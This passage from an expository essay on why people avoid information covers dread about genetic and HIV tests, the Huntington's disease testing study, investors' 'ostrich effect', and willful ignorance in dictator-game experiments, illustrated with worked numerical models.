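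The first bracket is the gain from better decisions, which is never negative, by Good's theorem. The second is the expected fall in distress, which can be positive or negative and is present even if the agent has no decision to make.

### A test for a disease gene

Clara has a 0.5 chance of carrying a gene that causes a serious disease. If she believes the probability is $p$, she suffers a dread of $100p^2$. Without a test, her dread is 25. A perfect test would raise it to 100 or lower it to 0 with equal chance, so her expected dread is 50 if she takes it.

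Suppose a treatment benefits carriers by 40 and harms everyone else by 40. Without the test, Clara's expected gain from the treatment is zero. With the test, she could take the treatment only if she is a carrier, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 40 = 20. That is less than the 25 in extra dread, so she declines the test. If the benefit and harm were both 60, her expected gain would be 30 and she would accept.

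The test raises her dread on average because the curve $100p^2$ bends upward, the opposite of the shape Good's proof needs. If her dread were $100p$, she would expect a dread of 50 with or without the test. If it were $100\sqrt{p}$, so that even a slight suspicion was hard to bear, she would expect about 71 without the test and 50 with it, and she would want to be tested even if there were no treatment.

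Anna could have made her test harmless by committing not to drink. This would not work for Clara, because her harm comes from the knowledge itself, not from a later choice. But in principle a doctor could read the result and give her either the treatment or an identical placebo without telling her which. She would gain the 20 and her belief would stay at 0.5.

A less accurate test can also be better for her than a perfect one. If the test is right 70% of the time, a bad result raises her belief to 0.7 and a good one lowers it to 0.3. Her expected dread is (49 + 9)/2 = 29, which is 4 more than without the test. After a bad result, the treatment, which benefits or harms her by 40, has an expected value of 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 40 = 16. She gets a bad result half the time, so her expected gain from treatment is 8. This test is therefore worth 8 − 4 = 4 to her, while the perfect one is worth −5. At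 90% accuracy, the gain and the extra dread are both 16, so the test is worth 0.

Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, analyse this choice of accuracy in general and derive the conditions under which someone prefers no information at all. They use a simple version of Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's 2001 theory, in which people estimate the odds correctly but their expectations about the future affect how they feel now. Epstein (2008), in *Living with Risk*, derives from axioms a related model in which people may choose between gambles partly to reduce anxiety or to savour a good prospect for longer.

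On Clara's curve, a perfect test raises her expected dread from 81 to 90 at a prior of 0.9, and from 1 to 10 at a prior of 0.1. The increase is 9 both times, so she is as reluctant to hear news that will almost certainly be good as news that will almost certainly be bad. Golman and colleagues object that many models make this prediction even though people are keener to look when they expect good news.

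### Believing what is comfortable

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that destroys movement and thinking, usually from about the age of 40, and kills about 20 years after it starts. There is no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show with certainty whether a person has the gene. The result matters for decisions about having children, saving and retiring.

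*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data from a study of 1,001 people at risk of Huntington disease who had not taken the genetic test when they enrolled. From 1999 to 2010, investigators at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada saw them roughly every nine months, asked how likely they thought they were to carry the gene, and examined them for signs of the disease.

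Only about 7% took the test during the study, and about 5% did so before showing any signs. The laboratory charges $200–300. When asked at enrolment why they had not been tested, 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty, while 20% called the financial cost an important reason and 8% said the same of the time. Some Americans also fear that insurers will find out, which would be a strategic reason like the farmers'. But the testing rate was only slightly higher in Canada (7% against 5%), where this matters less.

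Many participants were also far too optimistic. Among untested people whose examiners were at least 99% sure they had the disease, the average estimate of the chance was 52%, and 11% thought there was no chance. The examiners did not share their ratings, so some of these people may not have noticed their own signs. Oster and colleagues allowed for this when they compared beliefs with the severity of people's signs, and a large gap remained.

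People who were unsure also lived much as if they were healthy. Those who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not, and those who were unsure retired at the same rate as the non-carriers.

Clara's case cannot explain these findings, because she knows her odds. Oster and colleagues instead use a theory by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005), in which people hold the belief that best balances pleasant anticipation against the mistakes a false belief causes. They need not choose the belief consciously and may just overlook the evidence against it.

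Suppose that a healthy life is worth 100, a life with the disease is worth 0, and planning for the wrong one subtracts 50. Anticipating a life is worth 0.6 times as much as living it. An untested woman with a 50% risk can believe that she is healthy and plan accordingly, which gives her 60 from anticipation. Her actual life is worth 50 on average, minus an average loss of 25 because she will have planned wrongly if she is ill, so her total is 60 + 50 − 25 = 85. If she takes the test, she always plans correctly, but she can look forward only to the life she will really have. Her average total is then 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80, so the test is worth −5.

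She cannot unlearn the result, so taking the test removes her option of believing that she is well. If anticipation had a weight of only 0.4, her total would be 65 without the test and 70 with it, and she would take the test.

More generally, as long as an untested person with risk $p$ believes she is healthy, the test is worth

$$p\,(\text{loss from planning wrongly} - \text{gain from false hope}),$$

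which is $p(50-60)$ in the first case and $p(50-40)$ in the second. When the value is positive, it grows with the risk. This agrees with the study, in which testing was most common among people with the clearest signs.

However, the model does not fit the study's findings perfectly. With an anticipation weight of 0.4, if the woman's risk is above 80%, she does better to plan for illness while still believing that her chances are even. The value of the test then falls, and it is negative above a risk of about 89%, but in the study people with unmistakable signs were the most likely to be tested. Oster and colleagues add a separate motive for people who no longer doubt that they are ill but need proof, for example to claim disability benefits.

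Oster and colleagues also ask whether people with accurate beliefs and no feelings about the future could have behaved in the same way. Such people would live as if they were healthy up to a 90% risk only if planning for illness and staying healthy were at least nine times as bad as planning for health and falling ill. The researchers asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather have children too early or too late, and whether they would rather retire too early or too late. Opinion was almost evenly divided, so the survey gave no sign of such a large difference, although people at risk of Huntington's disease might answer differently. No model that assumes accurate beliefs and no feelings about the future can explain the 52%.

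Trimmer and colleagues point to a puzzle in the theory. A person deciding whether to stay untested must in some sense know the true probability, since she weighs it against the comfort of believing something else.

### Not wanting to think about it

In another theory, by Russell Golman and George Loewenstein, people know the odds but suffer only to the extent that they pay attention to them. News attracts attention, especially if it is surprising. A man who suspects that he has HIV may rarely think about it, but a positive test would make it hard to think about anything else.

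Trimmer and colleagues set out when such a man declines the test. Let $p$ be his probability of having HIV, $m$ the benefit of treatment if he has it, and $d$ how unpleasant it is to think about being infected. He pays attention $w$ to the question now and would pay $w_+$ after a positive result. $H(p)$ is the entropy of his belief, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when he is sure and highest when the odds are even. He stays ignorant if

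$$p\,m + w\,H(p) < (w_+ - w)\,p\,d.$$

The left side is the expected benefit of treatment plus the satisfaction of his curiosity, and the right side is the expected pain of the extra attention.

For example, let $p = 0.5$, $m = 6$, $d = 10$ and $w = 0.2$, and suppose that a positive result would add 0.8 to his attention. Measured in bits, $H(0.5) = 1$. The left side is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and the right side is 4, so he declines. If a friend's diagnosis then kept the question constantly on his mind and raised $w$ to 1.2, the left side would be 4.2 and he would take the test. The odds and the treatment would be the same, but declining the test would no longer keep his mind off the subject.

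If the belief is pleasant to think about, $d$ is negative, and the extra attention becomes a reason to look. Unlike Clara, such a person can therefore avoid bad news and seek out good news.

Golman and colleagues tested these predictions in five online experiments with 2,361 participants, using information that could not help with any decision. In one, people tried to solve picture puzzles for a $2 bonus. Those who failed the last puzzle could see the answer if they kept clicking a button, without knowing how many clicks it would take. People clicked more readily if that puzzle alone had probably cost them the bonus than if they had failed several. In other experiments, they were keener to see an answer straight away than a day later, and keener to see their test score when they expected it to be good. These results support the theory's account of curiosity, but the stakes were much lower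 than in a medical diagnosis.

Golman and colleagues' survey of information avoidance describes an experiment with higher stakes, in which people could give up $10 to avoid the result of a herpes test. 5% did so for type 1 of the virus, and 16% for type 2, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants considered more serious. Since they paid not to know, neither the price of a test nor the trouble of getting one can explain their choice.

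Fear is harder to identify when people merely fail to collect a test result. The same survey describes a study of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, in which 18% of those who had taken a test never returned for the result. Only 23% of these, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they were afraid of it.

### Investors who look away

An investor who hears on the news that the stock market has fallen can guess that her own shares have fallen too, but does not know by how much until she checks. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) assume that checking makes the news feel stronger, gets her used to her new wealth sooner, and changes how much she dislikes the risk of a surprise about her own shares.

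If she is indifferent to risk, only the first two matter. Suppose that the news suggests a gain of 10, that checking magnifies her feelings by half, and that if she doesn't check, a fifth of the gain will still feel new later. If she checks, she enjoys 15 now and nothing later. If she doesn't, she enjoys 10 now and 2 later, so checking is worth 3. After a suggested loss of 10, every number changes sign and checking is worth −3, so she checks after good news and waits after bad news. She would do the reverse if checking magnified her feelings by less than the fraction that would still feel new later.

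Karlsson and colleagues tested this on two sets of records of how often people logged in to their accounts. The first covered the Swedish state pension system from January 2002 to October 2004 and averaged about 10,900 log-ins a day. The second covered the American fund manager Vanguard from January 2006 to June 2008 and averaged about 417,000. For each day, they compared the stock index with its average over the previous four days.

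In Sweden, a 1% higher index was associated with 120 to 140 more visits to check a balance, just over 1% of the daily average. At Vanguard, it was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 more log-ins, roughly 4–6%.

Karlsson and colleagues used the Swedish records to check whether investors log in more when prices rise only because they trade more then. The correlation between visits and the index was 0.35 with the number of trades held constant, while the correlation between trades and the index was only 0.04 with the number of visits held constant. They also considered whether newspapers and television might cover rising markets more, but knew of no evidence for it.

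These were daily totals, which cannot show what any one investor did. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) followed individual accounts and found that log-ins fell by 9.5% after market declines. The pattern held for returns over a day, a week and a month. Investors also paid less attention when the VIX, an index of expected volatility, was high. They logged in much more often than they traded.

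Golman and colleagues also note in their survey that investors in the same study were more likely to log in several times over a weekend when the market had gone up, although the market was closed and they could learn nothing new from a second visit. This behavior is hard to explain by a need for information, but it makes sense if people enjoy looking at good news.

Another model explains why investors look rarely in general. *Information Aversion* (Andries and Haddad, 2017, last revised 2026) assumes that people fear a flow of news. In a simplified example, an investor feels each loss twice as strongly as a gain, and her shares rise or fall by 10 each day with equal chance. If she checks daily, each look gives her an expected ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, or −10 over two days. If she checks only on the second day, she sees a gain of 20 with probability 1/4, no change with probability 1/2, and a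 loss of 20 with probability 1/4, which gives her an expected 5 − 10 = −5. She ends up with the same knowledge and half the distress, because gains and losses can cancel out before she sees them.

In Andries and Haddad's model, investors check their portfolios less often if they are more risk-averse, or when prices are low or volatile. Andries and Haddad find that these investors would be better off with an alert after a sharp fall. With such alerts, even people who never check would hear about events that call for action. Andries and Haddad suggest that banks and brokers could manage the flow of news for their clients.

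### Expecting to be disappointed

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers an explanation from the theory of learning. A *prediction error* is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it predicted. Gershman proposes that agents, whether people or artificial systems, choose goals by the prediction errors they expect to come. If $V$ is what a course of action is really worth and $\hat V$ is the agent's estimate, the expected total of future errors is

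$$U = V - \hat V.$$

Someone who values their prospects at 80 when they are worth 50 will eventually be disappointed by 30, and will avoid information that would bring the disappointment sooner. Someone who values the same prospects at 20 will be pleasantly surprised, and will want to know more. Gershman cites the optimism of people at risk of Huntington's disease as an example of the first case.

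The second case may explain why animals want useless news. In an experiment from 1974, pigeons could choose an option that always gave food or one that gave it half the time. They preferred the less reliable option, but only if a coloured light signalled beforehand whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the delay before the food made the pigeons undervalue it, so the light came as a pleasant surprise.

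An agent cannot expect to be disappointed by its own estimate, for the same reason that posteriors average back to the prior. Gershman's agent must therefore somehow react to a gap that it has not yet corrected, which could happen just after a bad hint. Gershman cites an experiment by David Eil and Justin Rao in which people received partial results of an intelligence test or of ratings of their looks. Those whose first results were worse than they expected were less likely to ask for the rest, and some paid not to see them.

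The theories differ most clearly in what would persuade a reluctant person to look.

| Theory | Why knowing hurts | What would make the person look |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory feelings | Certainty of illness is much worse than suspicion | More to lose from a wrong decision about treatment, or a less accurate test |
| Chosen optimism | The person loses a comforting false belief | A greater loss from acting on the false belief |
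| Attention | Bad news is hard to stop thinking about | Being unable to forget the question anyway |
| Fear of news flows | Every separate loss hurts | Fewer reports, each covering a longer period |
| Prediction errors | The truth is worse than the estimate | A more pessimistic estimate |

### A failed theorem or a missing payoff

Good's theorem applies only when making an observation does not itself change the value of the outcomes. If dread counts as part of the outcome, Clara's test does not meet this condition. The proof by counting plans fails for the same reason, because her expected dread is 50 if she takes the test and ignores the result, but 25 if she does not take it.

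As with the regulator's limit on belief, no table of losses for each state and action can reproduce Clara's dread, because $100p^2$ is not linear in $p$. The outcome has to include her belief, so that being a carrier and knowing it differs from being a carrier and not knowing it. With outcomes described this way, she is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who refuses information that would make her worse off.

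This defence of the theorem is too easy to make, because a large enough dread would explain any refusal of information. Trimmer and colleagues warn that some models only give the behaviour a new name, like the doctor in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormitive properties". They recommend looking for predictions of things that nobody knew beforehand.

The idea that beliefs can be painful or pleasant in themselves explains more than the fact that people avoid information. It also fits the findings that people avoid the more frightening herpes result more often, and that investors return at weekends to look at gains they have already seen. The evidence for any particular theory is weaker. Oster and colleagues found that Guy Mayraz's model of wishful thinking fits the Huntington data almost as well as a model of chosen optimism does. Most of the theories also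 don't explain why people have these feelings. Trimmer and colleagues observe that natural selection acts on behaviour and not on happiness, so a full explanation would need to include how a dread that keeps people from useful treatment could have evolved.

Whether refusing information is a mistake depends partly on whether such feelings should count. In their survey, Golman and colleagues treat the pleasure and pain of beliefs as a legitimate part of people's welfare. Oster and colleagues agree that people who stay untested in their model are doing what is best for themselves, and they warn against accidentally revealing genetic results to people. But people may judge the choice differently when they live with its consequences. In the example with an anticipation weight of 0.6, the woman who stays untested gains 30 in hope and loses 25 in her actual life. If she gave no weight to the hope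 once it had passed, she would wish she had taken the test.

The theories also matter for public health, because avoiding a test for an infectious disease can harm other people. Making a test cheaper will do little if price isn't what stops people from taking it. In one study in Malawi that Oster and colleagues cite, 20% of people did not collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to do so. Oster and colleagues expect it to help more to show people what they could do differently if they knew their results. Clara would take the test if the treatment's benefit to carriers and its harm to everyone else both rose from 40 to 60. If both stayed at 40, a payment of just over 5 would also persuade her.

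## Ignorance as an excuse

Savage's shopper was glad to taste a grape before deciding how many pounds to buy, but she may be less eager to hear whether the grower exploits the workers who picked the grapes. Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, points out that we always want to know whether food will taste good, but may not want to know what harm we do by buying it. Clara would have dreaded a bad test result even if she had nothing to decide, but the shopper avoids the news because it would oblige her, in her own eyes or in other people's, to give something up.

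### A free button

The best-known experiment on this kind of avoidance is in Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). One participant, the dictator, chose between two ways of paying herself and an anonymous receiver. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the receiver $1, and option B paid each of them $5. When dictators could see all the payments, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the receiver got $4 more.

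Other dictators knew their own payments but not the receiver's, which a coin flip had in effect decided.

| Option | Dictator gets | Receiver gets if interests conflict | Receiver gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

These dictators could click a button to find out for free which column applied. Of them, 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Among those who clicked and found a conflict, 75% chose B, about the same share as in the group that had seen everything. But because so many did not click, only 37% of all the dictators whose interests conflicted with the receiver's chose B, half the share in that group. Judging from the percentages, there were only 16 dictators in each column, so the figures are rough.

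Caring about the receiver's money cannot explain this. Suppose a dictator values each dollar to the receiver at $w$ dollars of her own. If she knows that their interests conflict, B is worth $5+5w$ to her and A is worth $6+w$, so she chooses B if $w$ exceeds 1/4. If she doesn't click, the receiver gets $3 on average either way, so she chooses A, which is worth $6+3w$. If she clicks, she can make sure the receiver gets $5 in both cases and still earn $5.50 on average, which is worth $5.5+5w$. Clicking is therefore worth $2w-0.5$, which is positive whenever $w$ exceeds 1/4, so everyone who would choose B with full information should click.

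Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, likewise concludes that the experiment rules out theories in which people care only about who ends up with what. Dana, Weber and Kuang argue that many people choose B mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

People also avoid being asked to share. *I Don't Want to Hear About it* (Nyborg, 2008) describes an experiment by Edward Lazear and colleagues in which most participants shared some of $10 with another person. In the next round, they could "pass" and keep $10 without having the option to share. Most passed, including many who had been generous, and the total amount shared fell by about half. Some still passed when it cost them money.

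### How common it is

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty percent of participants avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everybody had it.

In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant across 14 studies with the hidden-payoff game. That is almost the same rate as in the original experiment, but it ranged from 16% to 73% across studies. Ignorance was more common under time pressure and less common when information was cheaper. It also fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and further when the payoffs appeared unless they asked not to see them. In one Norwegian experiment,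 78% of dictators looked.

Informed advisers do not necessarily stop people from avoiding information. In an experiment by Ivan Soraperra and colleagues, dictators could choose among competing advisers who knew the receiver's payoffs. About a quarter of dictators preferred advisers who kept quiet, and having advisers did not make dictators noticeably more generous.

### Self-image, reputation or inattention

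A dictator may not press the button because she wants to protect her opinion of herself, because she wants to protect other people's opinion of her, or because she is lazy or inattentive. Only the first two reasons give the information a negative value. A dictator who overlooks the button would not mind seeing the payoffs.

Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, model people who judge their own character by their actions. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would choose B if they knew that interests conflicted, and 40 would choose A. Anyone who clicks the button, finds a conflict and chooses A learns that she is one of the 40. But if all 40 avoid clicking, and 20 of the fair-minded 60 also don't click because they are distracted, someone who hasn't clicked can still believe there is a one-in-three chance that she is fair-minded. Not clicking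 works as an excuse only because some fair-minded people also fail to click.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, had dictators open folders and take their money from envelopes, so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even without an audience, 53% chose not to see the receiver's payoff. With full information, 78% of dictators chose B, compared with 22% of those who had a conflict of interests but had to choose whether to look. Concern for reputation is an unlikely explanation, and so is laziness, since dictators had to open a folder marked either "reveal" or "do not reveal". But the sample was tiny, and the 22% appears to be two people out of nine.

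In the opposite test, the dictator is fully informed and experimenters vary what the receiver will learn. Spiekermann describes one by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner, in which 701 members of the German public decided how much of either €1,000 or €3,000 to share. When receivers would not find out which sum it was, 7.6% gave exactly €500 out of €3,000, as if splitting the smaller sum equally, compared with 2.6% when receivers would find out. A dictator cannot fool herself about a sum she has seen, so the difference reflects concern about what receivers think.

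Inattention is harder to rule out. A common method is to subtract the share of people who choose selfishly with full information from the share who avoid information. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, the difference is 44 − 26 = 18 percentage points, which researchers might attribute to image concerns. Exley and Kessler (2023) object that the subtraction does not isolate image concerns, because selfish people may also avoid information to protect their image, and unselfish people may avoid it because they are lazy, inattentive or confused.

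Exley and Kessler therefore added control conditions that changed the game as little as possible but left participants with no image to protect. In their 2021 version, which had 4,626 participants, 66% to 81% of the avoidance remained. If the same were true of the original experiment, image would account for 8 to 15 of the 44 percentage points. The published version, *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), had 6,421 participants and likewise found that image matters, but substantially less than one might have expected.

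This is the best evidence on the size of each motive, so the 40% in the meta-analysis overstates how many people expect to lose by looking. But inattention does not explain all of the avoidance. Grossman and Hua report that people readily click the button when ignorance would not excuse a selfish choice, and that some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money. They also cite work by Katharina Momsen and Markus Ohndorf, who argue the same.

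Some people know the facts but avoid thinking about them. *Willful Inattention* argues that this explains many cases that researchers have called willful ignorance. In Rabin's example of charity, anyone can picture a child whose life a donation would save, but few people choose to. A photograph may move people even though it tells them nothing new.

### A personal norm as a limit on belief

In Rabin's model, a moral rule constrains a shopper exactly as the legal limit constrains the manager. Suppose the grapes are worth 4 to a shopper, and buying them does harm of 10 if the grower exploits the workers and none otherwise. A *caring* shopper subtracts the expected harm from her pleasure, so she buys if the probability of exploitation is below 0.4. A *rule-following* shopper cares only about her own pleasure, but will not buy the grapes if that probability is above 0.4. The two make the same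 choice whatever probability they assign to exploitation.

The two shoppers differ in whether they want to know. At a belief of 0.3, the caring shopper values buying at 4 − 3 = 1. If she could find out the truth, she would buy only when the workers were well treated, which is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the information is worth 1.8 to her. The rule-following shopper already gets the full 4 because her rule allows the purchase. If she found out, she would get 2.8 on average, so the information is worth −1.2 to her.

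If the shopper believes there is a 0.5 chance that the workers were exploited, her rule forbids the purchase, so she looks for reassurance. Learning the truth would let her buy half the time, which is worth 2. A better source for her would lower her belief to 0.4 with probability 5/6 and otherwise prove that the workers were exploited, which is worth 5/6 × 4 ≈ 3.3. The caring shopper would pay nothing for that source, since buying at a belief of 0.4 is worth nothing to her. Rabin proves that, whatever information costs, a rule-follower is at least as likely to cause harm as a person who cares about the harm directly and would make the same choices at every belief.

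This has an odd implication for moral teaching. Suppose that half of all beggars deserve help. Giving a dollar to one who does is worth 4 to society, giving it to one who doesn't costs 1, and keeping it is worth 1. A rule-follower must give if the chance that the beggar deserves it is above 0.4. If a religion tells him to go by one fixed sign that is right 80% of the time, the average result is 2. If it tells him to use his own judgement, he will look for just enough doubt to keep his dollar five times out of six, and the average result is 1.5. (Rabin gives 1.6, but the probabilities behind that figure do not average back to the prior.)

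Leaflets that people can decline will not help much either, because the rule-followers who would change their behaviour are the ones who decline them. Information they cannot avoid may work. Nyborg reaches the same conclusion about consumers who feel a duty to contribute to good causes. As long as they think a cause is too unimportant to create a duty, they will pay not to learn more about it, but they contribute if a campaign informs them anyway. People who enjoy being useful to others would look for the information if it were free.

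### Where the likeness breaks down

Unlike the manager, who could look at her sensor in secret, the shopper cannot hide from herself what she learns. But nobody will stop her from breaking her own rule. In Larson and Capra's experiment, 60% of the dictators who looked and found a conflict chose A anyway.

A decision maker can also interpret a rule in her own favor. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which one person proposed how to split $10 with another. The proposer could offer an equal split, offer $2 and keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between the two. 81% of proposers thought the coin toss was fair, but only 51% of recipients did.

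A personal norm need not have a sharp limit, either. In Nyborg's model, the amount a person thinks she should contribute rises gradually from zero as she comes to believe the cause is more valuable. She therefore loses almost nothing from a signal that barely changes her belief, unlike the manager just below her legal limit.

The most important difference is that the shopper may endorse the norm. A manager who thinks the legal limit is too strict can avoid the sensor without going against her own judgement, but a shopper who thinks it is wrong to profit from exploitation risks doing what she considers wrong if she refuses to look. She therefore has a reason to apply the norm to her search for information too. Rabin shows that if someone's rule also requires her to look whenever a caring person would, she behaves just like the caring person. With a belief of 0.3, the rule-following shopper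 in the example would look if her guilt about not looking were more than 1.2. Nyborg adds that people may follow this duty only in part, as they do with other duties.

### Is it rational, and do people get the blame?

If the shopper's goal is to enjoy grapes without breaking her rule, refusing to look is as rational for her as it was for the manager. Rabin is uncomfortable with the idea that people do this knowingly, and thinks it more plausible that they manage not to notice how they select their information. On that view, avoiding the information serves the shopper's interests, but she could not keep doing it if she examined her own behavior.

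Spiekermann argues that people have an obligation to find out facts when they can easily do so and when the facts would help a well-meaning person act better. By this standard, a dictator in the hidden-payoff game who chooses A without looking is at fault for not clicking the button. A click would have let her raise the receiver's average payoff from $3 to $5 at an average cost to herself of only 50 cents. The choice of A is not itself unfair, because without the information B would also give the receiver $3 on average.

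Some participants may disagree in good faith about what fairness requires. Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest that some people think it requires a sacrifice only when they are certain that the sacrifice will help. These people do not see ignorance as an excuse for breaking the norm, because they do not think they are breaking it.

A few people avoid information for the opposite reason. Grossman and Hua report that some participants chose not to see payoffs to avoid being tempted to act selfishly, like the helper who never checked what a favour would require. This behaviour often disappears when the wording or incentives change slightly.

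In an experiment that Grossman and Hua cite, Björn Bartling and colleagues found that ignorance protects people from some blame. It can also spare them the heavier penalty for recklessness. Rabin notes that American companies did not have to test every potentially harmful chemical that their workers handled, but had to report any harm they knew of. A company that deliberately avoided available evidence about a dangerous product can still be guilty of negligence.

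Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the facts were hard to miss. Rabin quotes a speech that Richard von Weizsäcker, the president of West Germany, gave forty years after the end of the Second World War. Weizsäcker said that anyone who wanted to know could not have missed the deportation of the Jews, and that too many Germans later claimed to have known nothing about it.
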